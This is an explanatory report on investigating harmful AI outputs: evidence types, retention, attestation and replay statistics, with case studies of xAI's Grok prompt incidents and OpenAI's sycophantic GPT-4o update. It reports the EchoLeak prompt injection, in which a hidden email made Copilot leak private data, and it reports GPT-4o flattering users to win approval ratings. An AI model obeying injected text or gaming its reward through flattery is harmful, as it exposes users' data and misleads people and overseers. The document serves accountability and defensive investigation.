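# Evidence for investigating why an AI system produced harmful outputs

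## What records an AI system leaves and what each can prove

When an AI system produces something that the law or its operator's own rules prohibit, someone, perhaps a regulator, a court or the company's own staff, has to reconstruct what happened. Researchers call this AI forensics, a term that also covers using AI as a tool in ordinary computer forensics. Much of the practice in published standards for collecting, preserving and examining digital evidence also applies to AI systems. But these systems contain kinds of evidence that the older standards do not describe in detail, such as model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), prompts and retrieved documents. They may also give different answers when an investigator enters the same question twice.

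The field is young, and three recent frameworks cover most of what it offers investigators. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts evidence by how much access the investigator has to the system. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) lists the traces left by each stage of a system's life. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what information companies should keep and hand over. All three are proposals, and none is based on a large set of real investigations.

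### One request, step by step

Staeves and colleagues point out that ChatGPT and Claude each combine a model with a good deal of other software. Each layer can leave its own record.

The software starts from the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation and that users usually do not see. Investigators need the exact text in force when the system produced the harmful output, and its history of changes, because one edit can alter answers for every user at once, as happened with xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025. The user's input comes next and includes the question, any uploaded file and the earlier turns of the conversation. The inference log, which records requests to a model and its responses, should contain this input along with the time, model version and settings. Copies may also survive on the user's phone or laptop. If the text is gone, billing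 data may remain. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four meter each request in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An investigator may still confirm from this data that an exchange took place and roughly how long the answer was.

Many chatbots then search a document store or the web and add the passages they find to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Both the passages and a dated copy of the store they came from are useful records. The system prompt, conversation and retrieved passages together make up the context window, which is everything the model receives before it answers. Unless someone saves this text, it usually disappears when the request ends. An investigator who has only the user's question may then have only a small part of the input.

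A safety classifier may check the text before it reaches the model. This classifier is a separate model that scores inputs or outputs for prohibited content and can block or flag them. Each check can leave a record of the score, the category and the action taken. The score means little without the classifier configuration, which is the set of categories, score thresholds and actions in force at the time. For example, a score of 0.7 blocks a request if the threshold is 0.6 but not if it is 0.8.

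The model then computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one and repeats. The records from this step can include the answer, a reasoning trace (intermediate text that the user may never see), a version identifier, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random each pick is. Ezell and colleagues caution that a reasoning trace does not always match the process that led to the answer, so it is better treated as a lead than as an explanation.

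An output classifier may score the draft answer before the user sees it. A careful operator logs blocked drafts as well as delivered answers, because the blocked drafts indicate how often the model itself was producing prohibited material. Delivery leaves server and network logs, and sometimes marks in the file, such as a watermark or signed metadata about an image's origin. These marks let an investigator connect an image found elsewhere with the system that made it.

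Moderation comes last and can continue for months. Users report an answer, a flag goes to a reviewer, and someone closes the case or suspends the account. The moderation log records what the system and its staff scored, flagged, blocked, reported or reviewed, and what they did about it. Of the technical records along the path, it bears most directly on what the company knew.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, also leave records of tool calls and their results. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examined the open-source assistant OpenClaw. The researchers installed it in a virtual machine, copied the disk after every action and compared each copy with the previous one to learn which files had changed. The session transcripts contained the most information, with the conversation, reasoning traces and tool calls in one place.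 Old configurations survived as backup files, and some runtime logs were in a temporary directory. All these files were on the user's own machine, whereas the equivalent files for a hosted chatbot are on a company's servers, which causes most of the difficulties described below.

### What an investigator has to prove

Investigators of a harmful output have to establish what the system produced, what caused it, and what the company knew and decided. Evidence for one of these is often of little use for the others. A user's screenshot may be good proof of the words on the screen, but it does not show why the model wrote them. An email in which a manager accepts a risk may prove what the company knew without proving that the harm occurred.

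Staeves and colleagues give a rough measure of how hard each of these is to prove. They divided the life of an AI system into seven stages and listed the usable traces, or artifacts, that each stage produces. They paired the artifacts with questions an investigator might ask and judged whether established forensic techniques could answer those questions. The table summarizes their list.

| Stage | Examples of records | Question for the investigator | Do established methods of analysis suffice? |
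|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and quality assurance | Policies, risk assessments, audits, test results, monitoring, version history | Who was accountable? When did the behaviour start? | Yes |
| Data acquisition | Raw data, access logs, negotiations, payments | Where did the data come from? | Yes |
| Data preparation | Prepared data, processing pipelines, traces of labelling work | Did anyone alter the data? | Only after adaptation; some need new methods |
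| Model development | Final model, saved intermediate versions, training parameters | What is the model for, and what can it do? | No |
| Model integration | Prompt templates, input checks, output filters, tools | What does the AI do inside a malicious program? | No |
| Deployment | Packaged software, deployment pipelines, hosting agreements | Did anyone swap the model? | Yes |
| Use | Inputs, outputs, reasoning traces, tool calls, logs, caches | What did the user and the system do? | Yes |
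| Use | The same records | Did this input lead to that action? | No |

On these ratings, an investigator with the right documents can usually establish what happened and who was responsible, but the cause is harder to determine. Developers still train models largely by trying configurations and keeping the best, so an investigator can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether someone introduced a property deliberately. Methods for explaining a model's output exist, but nobody has evaluated their value as forensic evidence or quantified the error in their results, so a court would have reason to be wary of them.

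It therefore makes sense to start with the governance records, which are ordinary documents that need no special technique, and to examine the model itself only as a last resort. Staeves and colleagues tested their catalogue on the public file of a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a self-driving Uber test vehicle that struck a pedestrian. They classified 26 of the file's 30 AI-related records as governance and quality assurance, and the other four as sensor inputs and model outputs. This supports starting with governance records, but it is a single case, and the car had a human safety driver, so rules on fatigue, phones and drug tests add to the governance count. Staeves and colleagues drew the catalogue from the literature and do not claim that it is complete for other kinds of system.

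A weakness of governance records is that many companies scatter them across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a bank whose mortgage chatbot recommends an unsuitable product. To investigate, the bank needs that day's model version, prompt template and rollout settings, and the name of whoever approved them, all of which may be stored in different places. The paper proposes a single log that records human decisions alongside technical events. Each approval, or waiver of a normal safety control, would have an entry with an owner, a reason and a scope.

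The log uses a hash chain to make alterations visible. A hash is a short digest computed from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. Each entry's hash covers its own content and the previous entry's hash, so anyone who edits or deletes an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so it makes sense to store copies of the hashes with an outside timestamping service, which the proposal includes as an option. The chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. Ojewale and colleagues also say that such a log shows the order of events, and that causation has to be argued separately.

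### Telling rival causes apart

A prohibited output usually has several plausible explanations, and an investigator makes progress by finding the record on which they would differ.

| Suspected cause | Record to obtain | What would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Changed system prompt | Dated history of the prompt, with the person who approved each edit | The behaviour starts at the edit, across unrelated users, while the model version stays the same. Restoring the old text ends it. |
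| Weakened safety classifier | History of the classifier configuration; scores in the moderation log, including blocked drafts | The model was already producing such drafts. What changed was the threshold, the category list or the action. |
| Training data | Training record (documentation of the data, feedback and training runs behind a version); earlier model versions for comparison | The behaviour arrives with a new model version and persists after the investigator removes the system prompt and retrieved text. |
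| User manipulation | Complete conversation, including earlier turns and uploads | The behaviour depends on unusual wording or role-play. Plain requests for the same thing fail. |
| Poisoned retrieved text | Saved context window; dated copy of the retrieval store | The output follows instructions or claims in one document. Removing that document ends it. |
| Ordinary model error | All of the records above, plus results of repeated trials | Nothing changed and nobody attacked the system. The output recurs at a low, steady rate. |

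Dehghantanha and Homayoun list other possible causes, including a hidden backdoor and a different model swapped in along the supply chain. They also insist that investigators keep open the innocent explanation, that the model worked as designed and still produced a harmful answer. An investigator reaches this explanation by ruling out the others, but a company may reach it because its logs are too sparse to rule anything out.

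The causes in the table can also combine. Ezell and colleagues borrow the idea of a causal chain from accident investigation, in which a weakness in the system combines with an unlucky or hostile circumstance. Their example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak private data without any action by the user. Public advisories describe what happened but do not establish why Copilot followed the instructions. The filters evidently missed both the hostile email and the outgoing data, but the model may have treated the hidden text as a request from the user, or it may have identified the text as hostile and followed it anyway. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace,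 and the change log of the defences before and after the fix.

Testing a system from outside does not replace such records, because a filter, a sampling rule and a trained behavior can all produce the same text. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a paper on undisclosed steering of language models, concludes that observing inputs and outputs alone cannot generally establish which layer of a system was responsible.

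### Who can reach the evidence, and how fast it disappears

Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise their framework around three levels of access. White-box access covers the model's weights and training data. Grey-box access covers the deployed system's logs, prompts and configuration, but not the model's internals. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, and an investigator needs the provider's cooperation to get anything more. The company that made the model typically has white-box access, and a business that deploys another firm's model typically has grey-box access. An outside regulator usually begins with black-box access. In practice the levels are not always distinct, and an investigator may have the logs without the system prompt, or the weights without the training data.

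The paper illustrates this with an invented case. A financial firm uses another company's AI agent, which begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. The provider examines its training data and links the behaviour to poisoned examples, which the framework grades as a high-confidence finding. The firm compares prompts, retrieved documents and tool records and finds that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, a medium-confidence finding. The regulator's finding is low confidence because it can show a pattern of harmful answers but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or the input, and the provider has since updated the model.

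The top grade seems generous. Staeves and colleagues say that no technique can yet adequately predict how a given piece of data will affect the finished model, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. White-box access seems necessary for a finding about training but may well not be sufficient. The party best placed to make such a finding is also often the one that would be liable, which creates a conflict of interest.

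Access also interacts with time. Computer investigators have long followed an "order of volatility", collecting first whatever will vanish first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose one for AI systems, in nine steps from the most fleeting evidence to the most lasting:

1. Accelerator memory: the intermediate calculations on the specialised chips that run the model. New work may overwrite them within a single request, and recovery generally depends on instruments that someone installed beforehand.
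2. The assembled context window, which survives only if the serving software logged it or someone intercepted it.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit, which an investigator can have only if a capture was running.
4. The main memory of the host computer, including the state of the agent software. Standard tools can copy it, but they do not yet read AI structures well.
5. Serving and inference logs, where the main doubt is whether the operator kept any.
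6. Retrieval stores, which are easy to copy and change whenever someone adds or removes a document.
7. Saved records of an agent's actions, and its accumulated memory.
8. Model weights and saved intermediate versions, stable but closed to anyone who does not hold them.
9. Training data, the training process and its history, the most stable of all and often the best evidence of poisoning.

The evidence that lasts longest, and that often explains most about a cause, usually stays with the developer, where outsiders have the most trouble reaching it. The proposal for this order calls the pattern the volatility-reachability inversion. The short-lived evidence near the top of the list is also of little help to outsiders, because it tends to exist only if the operator arranged to record it before anything went wrong. Regulators are left largely with the middle of the list: the logs, stores and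 traces that a company can hand over on demand. Laws that require logging, such as the EU AI Act, cover these records.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the resulting procedure "a first scaffold, not a validated standard", and say that nobody has evaluated it across a body of real investigations. For a regulator, the order has at least one gap, because it omits the emails, approvals and meeting notes that Staeves and colleagues would collect first. How long those records last depends more on a company's deletion policy than on the technology.

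### What companies should keep, and for how long

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies that deploy their models store, by default, complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, including filters and classifiers. They say each entry should include a timestamp, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data, and an identifier for the model or component. They also recommend that developers keep a change log for every new model version, covering training data, feedback, learning methods and changes to the surrounding software. If an agent uses tools, the developer should keep a record of what it tried to do with them, what the tools returned, and any errors.

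They suggest a default retention period for all logs, though no single figure, with an extension when an incident needs further investigation. They suggest longer storage from the outset in riskier settings, such as when an agent can spend a user's money or handles content about weapons. They cite as a model Anthropic's practice in 2025, which was to keep data for 30 days by default and up to two years for violations of its usage policies. For serious incidents, they also want companies to have secure arrangements ready for investigators to work with the original model version in its original environment. Much of this data is personal, and they accept that investigators should get full logs on request while incident reports carry redacted ones.

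AI companies keep some logs only briefly. Ansari, working from documentation dated May 2026, reports that OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to monitor abuse of its programming interface for 30 days by default. Google keeps its equivalent logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. Approved OpenAI customers can arrange for no retention at all. A complaint that reaches a regulator seven weeks after the event could arrive after OpenAI had deleted the log under its default policy, unless the company had flagged the exchange or someone had obtained a preservation order, which requires specified records to be kept but does not itself require anyone to hand them over. For some models on Google's platform, request and response logs are stored in the customer's own database, so a demand addressed only to Google might miss them.

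### Tying an output to a version, and keeping the evidence intact

Even if the log survives and contains a version name, an investigator has to trust that the name still refers to the system that was running at the time of the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify the missing tool as model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the exact model and configuration that produced it. Without it, an outside investigator who tests the current model is assuming that the same model caused the harm.

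The usual design relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that can sign a statement about the software it is running. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, a 2026 paper, describes a service that uses this design. Its signed software package includes the expected model revision and the digests of the model's files. At startup, a loader compares the downloaded weights and configuration with those digests, and the model loads only if they match. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* proposes also covering the filtering and sampling rules, with a signed log of every change to them. This addition matters to a regulator because a company can weaken a filter without changing the model.

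An investigator also needs to link the attested system to the particular output. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes a small experiment in which researchers combined a digest of an agent's recorded outcome with a fresh random number, then used a security module's key to sign the result together with the platform's state. Nobody could then substitute a different outcome and keep a valid signature. The researchers used a labelled stand-in for the model file and made no claim about the security of real hardware, so the experiment demonstrates little beyond the procedure.

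None of this is available to most investigators today. Ansari rates attestation of this kind as "near-term", two or three years from general use. Cloud companies already sell the underlying technology, but none of the four providers in his comparison offers it through the interfaces customers use to reach its models. He attributes the delay to product decisions. Attestation would also identify only which system produced an answer, not why it produced that answer.

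Once evidence leaves the system, investigators need to maintain a chain of custody, which is a documented history of who held the evidence and proof that nobody altered it. For fixed files such as weights and datasets, they compute a hash on receipt, store the file where nobody can change it, and log every transfer. A retrieval store or an agent's memory keeps changing, so investigators can only save a copy and record when they made it. If they made the copy a week after the incident, the hash proves that the copy is intact but not what the store or memory contained on the day of the incident.

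### Why running the request again may settle little

The natural way to test a suspected cause is to repeat the request, changing one component at a time. The first obstacle is that most chatbots pick their words partly at random. Outputs can vary even with the temperature set to zero, which makes the model always take the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this remaining variation to the way servers group requests into batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. Occasionally this changes which token the model picks, and everything after that token may then differ. In one trial by the company's researchers, described in the blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*,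 1,000 identical requests to a large open model gave 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The number and version of the chips can also matter, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

Operators can eliminate this source of variation by running the model in a deterministic mode, but this makes it slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for such a mode in SGLang, a program for serving models. Few operators of a busy public service are likely to accept that slowdown just to help a future investigator, and switching the mode on after an incident does not recover the conditions of the original request.

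Providers also change their systems without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, storing the weights at lower precision to save money, and editing the system prompt among the possible changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often such changes happen. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 model services from ten providers and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to its first output token. They counted a sustained shift in those probabilities as a suspected change, and found 37 across 29 services and seven providers. Most involved open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which users might expect to be more stable. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services they monitored.

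When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to give details and two did not reply. The method detected 37 shifts in behaviour but cannot establish what caused them, because it cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. Even so, a regulator who begins testing two months after an incident cannot assume that the system has not changed.

Retrieved material also changes when a web page is updated, an employee deletes a document, or an agent adds to its memory. Gruber and Hilgert argue more generally that the model, its environment and the growing context jointly determine what an agent does, so identical inputs may leave different traces.

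Replays can fail to reproduce a harmful output even when nothing has changed. Suppose a chatbot gives a prohibited answer to a certain request once in every 1,000 attempts. The probability of seeing that answer at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the rate. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 63%, so an investigator who runs 1,000 replays has about a 37% chance of never seeing the answer. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the investigator needs about 3,000 replays.

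The same calculation can put an upper bound on the rate when no replay produces a prohibited answer. After 1,000 such replays, the 95% upper bound is the rate p at which that result would have only a 5% probability. Solving (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05 gives p of about 0.003, or 0.3%. A company that reports this result to a regulator has not ruled out a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 prohibited answers a day on a service that receives a million such requests daily.

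Comparing two causes takes even more replays. Suppose an investigator suspects that a prompt change raised the rate from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take roughly 7,800 replays with each prompt. Both sets would need the original model version, classifier configuration and retrieved text. A regulator with only public access to the chatbot cannot arrange that, and a company can do so only if it kept all three.

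## Grok's altered instructions in 2025: system prompts as evidence

A company that investigates its own chatbot within hours of a failure avoids many of these obstacles, because the model, prompt and filters are usually still in place. xAI was in that position twice in 2025. In May its chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and in July it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Both times xAI blamed instructions its systems had given the model, rather than the model. (xAI now belongs to SpaceX under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).) Its explanations are plausible, but outsiders have had to rely on xAI's word for most of the evidence.

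### May: an edit that skipped review

Grok replies on the social network X when a user types "@grok" in a post. On 14 May 2025 it began giving off-topic replies. When a user asked about the salary of the baseball player Max Scherzer, Grok discussed white genocide and an anti-apartheid song, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The off-topic replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

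xAI gave its explanation late the next day. Someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 AM PST on 14 May, as Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide conspiracy* reported. The change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not quote the instruction, name the employee or say when the change ended, so the estimate of a few hours comes from people watching the replies. Nor did it describe how it had traced the behaviour to the edit. The link is easy to believe anyway, since many unrelated questions suddenly produced the same topic. Even the start time needs checking, though. California was on daylight time in May, so 3:15 AM PST was 4:15 AM on local clocks. This is probably a slip, but an hour matters to someone matching an edit to a login record.

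The company admitted that the change had "circumvented" its code review process for prompts and promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It also promised a round-the-clock monitoring team and began publishing its prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers store code along with its history.

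xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said then that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone. In May xAI also attributed a reply doubting the Holocaust's death toll to the unauthorized edit, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. It is hard to see how an instruction about South Africa would cause that. The exact text might settle the matter.

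### July: retired instructions return

On 4 July Elon Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". By 8 July the bot was posting antisemitic replies, and within one hour it repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times, according to the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

xAI apologised that Friday and gave a much fuller account than in May. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it, and a Dutch page, *Groks instructies*, reposts the thread. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that prepares the input before it reaches the model. The update unintentionally appended eleven old instructions that the company had retired. xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 PM on 8 July, some 16 hours later. It said that no other service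 using its models was affected.

xAI said it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find which wording was responsible. An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes. The company blamed three of the eleven instructions. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending the politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the user's post, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said that together they led Grok to echo hateful posts from earlier in a thread when it should have refused.

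xAI then deleted the appended block, rewrote the surrounding system, and reran the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. It also reported adding new monitoring and pre-release processes, and promised to publish the bot's new prompt.

In the Dutch repost, the appended instructions include "You tell like it is", while the line that xAI blames begins "You tell it like it is". The missing word may be a copying error and barely affects the meaning, but it would change a hash and gives an investigator good reason to ask for the original file.

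### Testing an instruction by removing it

xAI's claim about the three lines is a causal one, and a with-and-without test can support it. The investigator would:

1. Collect the threads that triggered bad replies, plus a random sample of ordinary ones.
2. Run each thread many times with the suspect instructions and many times without them, in mixed order, keeping the model version, filters, settings and retrieved text the same.
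3. Have people who do not know which prompt produced each reply mark the prohibited ones, using criteria written in advance.
4. Compare the two rates.

In a hypothetical test, 1,000 runs with the instructions produce 60 antisemitic replies and 1,000 runs without them produce two. The difference is 5.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.3 to 7.3, so chance is a poor explanation. This calculation assumes the runs are independent. If all 60 replies came from three threads, the result would mostly reflect those threads.

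Finding the responsible lines within a block is harder. If either of two lines is enough to cause the behaviour, removing only one won't stop it, so neither will appear responsible. Testing every combination of eleven instructions would take 2^11, or 2,048, versions of the prompt. Investigators can test fewer by removing each line in turn from the full block, adding each line alone to a clean prompt, and then trying all eight combinations of the three lines that seem most likely to be responsible. The company's statement doesn't include rates, the number of runs or a list of the combinations xAI tried.

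Rerunning the triggering threads only after the fix can make the fix look more effective than it was, because some threads would have produced harmless outputs on a second attempt even with the old instructions. A fair comparison needs fresh runs with both the old and new instructions.

A simultaneous model update would invalidate the test if the "with" runs used the old model and the "without" runs used the new one. This was a danger in July, when xAI changed several things within a few days. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that over the holiday weekend xAI had added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims. On 8 July the Grok account announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests a new filter. xAI also temporarily rolled back the published prompt, and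 it launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. Comparing the public bot before and after the incident would therefore have meant comparing different prompts, filters and models at once. If both models are still available, an investigator can separate the effects of the model and the instructions by running each model with and without the instructions.

Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told members of Congress in August that the incident was "a bug, plain and simple" and involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, according to Jewish Insider. That may be true, but the model may still have been unusually easy to push toward such outputs. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, doubted that the published line alone could have caused the behaviour, and was confident it would not have done so in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The same doubt applies to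 the appended lines. An investigator could run them on earlier versions of Grok and on other companies' models. If only the July model praised Hitler, its training would be part of the cause.

Mowshowitz also relays reports that the private version of Grok behaved normally. This fits xAI's account but doesn't confirm it, because the private version may also have had a different prompt. He describes a run of partisan answers, then one about Jewish executives in Hollywood, before the worst material appeared. The timing of these earlier replies would be more informative, because any posted before 11 PM on 7 July must have had some other cause.

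Grok's own explanation is poor evidence of the cause. Its replies to users included the claim that "Elon's recent tweaks" had weakened its filters, and House members repeated the claim in a letter to Musk. A model can sometimes repeat an instruction that is in its context window, as Grok did in February, but it has no access to the company's change records unless someone supplies them.

### What the published prompts could and could not prove

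xAI's public repository covers both its chat assistant and the bot on X. Each saved edit, or commit, has a date and shows which words changed. This can be useful evidence. In mid-July, for example, xAI said that Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's opinions before answering some questions. Willison (2025) found the commit meant to correct this, which told the model to rely on "independent analysis" rather than the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. An investigator could use such a commit to date the company's response and to show that it knew of the problem by then.

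Published prompts also let outsiders run tests. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its programming interface, using the system prompts that xAI had published at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method and reports that a version without these prompts gave much more neutral answers. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right and about a third to the left. If the model was the same throughout, this is decent evidence that the prompts changed the answers. The Decoder also calls the slant deliberate. Musk's public complaints about particular answers, followed by edits to the prompt, are better evidence of intent than the test is.

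The same method could not have reproduced the events of 8 July. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that the "tell it like it is" line appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and it says the line came from code that added text to the prompt later. The public record misled many outsiders into blaming the visible "politically incorrect" line. xAI has not said whether it tested that line together with the appended ones, so it may also have contributed.

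Some behaviour has no matching instruction in the system prompt. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Grok 4's official prompt did not tell it to consult Musk's views. Publishing prompts still seems worthwhile, because it takes little effort and lets anyone date a visible edit. It also gave Willison something to check xAI's explanation against. But a regulator should treat the repository as the company's statement about its prompt until other records confirm that the same text was in use.

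### The records behind the repository

| Record | What it could settle about the 2025 incidents |
|---|---|
| Private commit history, including retired instructions | The exact wording of the May edit; when xAI wrote and retired the July lines |
| Author and approver of each change | Whose account made the May edit, and whether anyone signed it off |
| Access logs and permissions | Who was logged in at the time, and how many people could change the live prompt alone |
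| Review rules and waivers | What "unauthorized" meant in May; whether the new checks covered code that adds text to a prompt |
| Deployment logs | When each change reached users, and when it stopped |
| Saved context windows, or hashes of the full prompt | Whether the published text was the text in force |
| Ablation results, with model version | Whether the three lines made the difference, and by how much |

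The author's name on a commit does not by itself prove who made the change, because Git, the software that records the history, lets users enter any name. An investigator also needs the login records or a cryptographic signature. Even these identify an account, not the person who asked for the change. If a manager requested the May edit in conversation, the repository might show only the employee who typed it.

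For the July incident, an earlier decision about the retired instructions may matter more than the decision to update the code. Whoever made the update could easily have been unaware that it would revive those instructions. An investigator would want to know who wrote them, what problems led xAI to retire them, and why they were still in the code. The investigator would also need the review rules, because a check that applied only to edits of the prompt file could have missed this change.

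### What lawmakers and regulators asked for

House members led by Tom Suozzi, Josh Gottheimer and Don Bacon wrote to Musk in July 2025. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm Over Grok* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2025) reproduces their letter, which asked what xAI had changed on 4 July, including the model's parameters, training data, fine-tuning and moderation systems. Lim's reply, as Jewish Insider quotes it, covers the 7 July update but not the improvements Musk had announced on 4 July. The members also, understandably, wanted the offensive posts removed immediately, but the posts were evidence, and an investigator would want X to save copies of them and the surrounding threads first.

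A second letter came on 21 July from fourteen senators and two House members. They asked what checks xAI had introduced after May, whether the July update had followed a different process, and whether tests before release had given any warning. These are good questions about who made which decisions, but the letter requested written answers by 11 August, not the underlying logs, which members of Congress writing on their own cannot compel a company to produce.

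The European Commission has stronger powers. On 19 September 2025 it sent X an information request about Grok that included questions on the antisemitic posts, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into Grok's deployment on X, prompted largely by sexualised images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, still treated the case as open on 3 December 2026. In March 2026 X was investigating new racist posts by Grok, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). The change history would help to show whether the July repair had failed or something else had gone wrong.

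## OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update: training records as evidence

An investigator can test a suspect prompt by deleting it and running the model again. The effects of training are harder to test this way, because training adjusts weights throughout the model and nobody can cleanly undo one part of it. OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model exploiting the quirks of the people who rate it instead of giving better answers. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations, which include a good deal about what the company knew before release but are much less conclusive about the cause.

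### What changed in training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model. Staff start with a pre-trained base model and train it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

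The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Its other changes included fresher data and a different use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user). OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.4 points higher. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the honest answer still leads by 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.02 points. Suppose another change then lowers the honest answer's overall score by 0.05 points. Without the thumbs signal, its lead only falls from 0.30 to 0.25. With the thumbs signal, the flattering answer leads by 0.03,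 and training begins to favour flattery. Someone who tested each change separately would have seen the honest answer score higher both times.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, gave the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time. This is compatible with the later account but is a different causal claim. Removing the thumbs signal should fix the problem if user feedback alone was responsible, but if the combination was responsible, removing one of the other changes might also fix it. The revision may simply reflect a few more days of work, which an investigator would want to see. Ezell and colleagues cite the update as an incident whose cause was not obvious even to the developer.

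Retraining the model with different combinations of the changes would settle which ones made it sycophantic, but each combination needs its own round of training, which takes far more computing than rerunning a chatbot with a line missing from its prompt. Testing models that already exist may be a less computing-intensive way to start. OpenAI says it often tests adjustments independently before combining them, so models with only one of the changes may already have existed in April. Running the same sycophancy test on those models, the previous GPT-4o and the combined update would show which changes mattered most. An investigator should therefore ask the company early on to preserve these trial models. Neither post includes such a comparison.

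### What OpenAI knew before release

OpenAI reviewed the update in several ways. Results "generally looked good" on its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. In A/B tests, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it.

The A/B result was weak evidence against sycophancy because OpenAI judged these tests partly by thumbs ratings, which were also part of the new training reward. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would probably do well. OpenAI concluded that the tests lacked the right signals to detect the problem.

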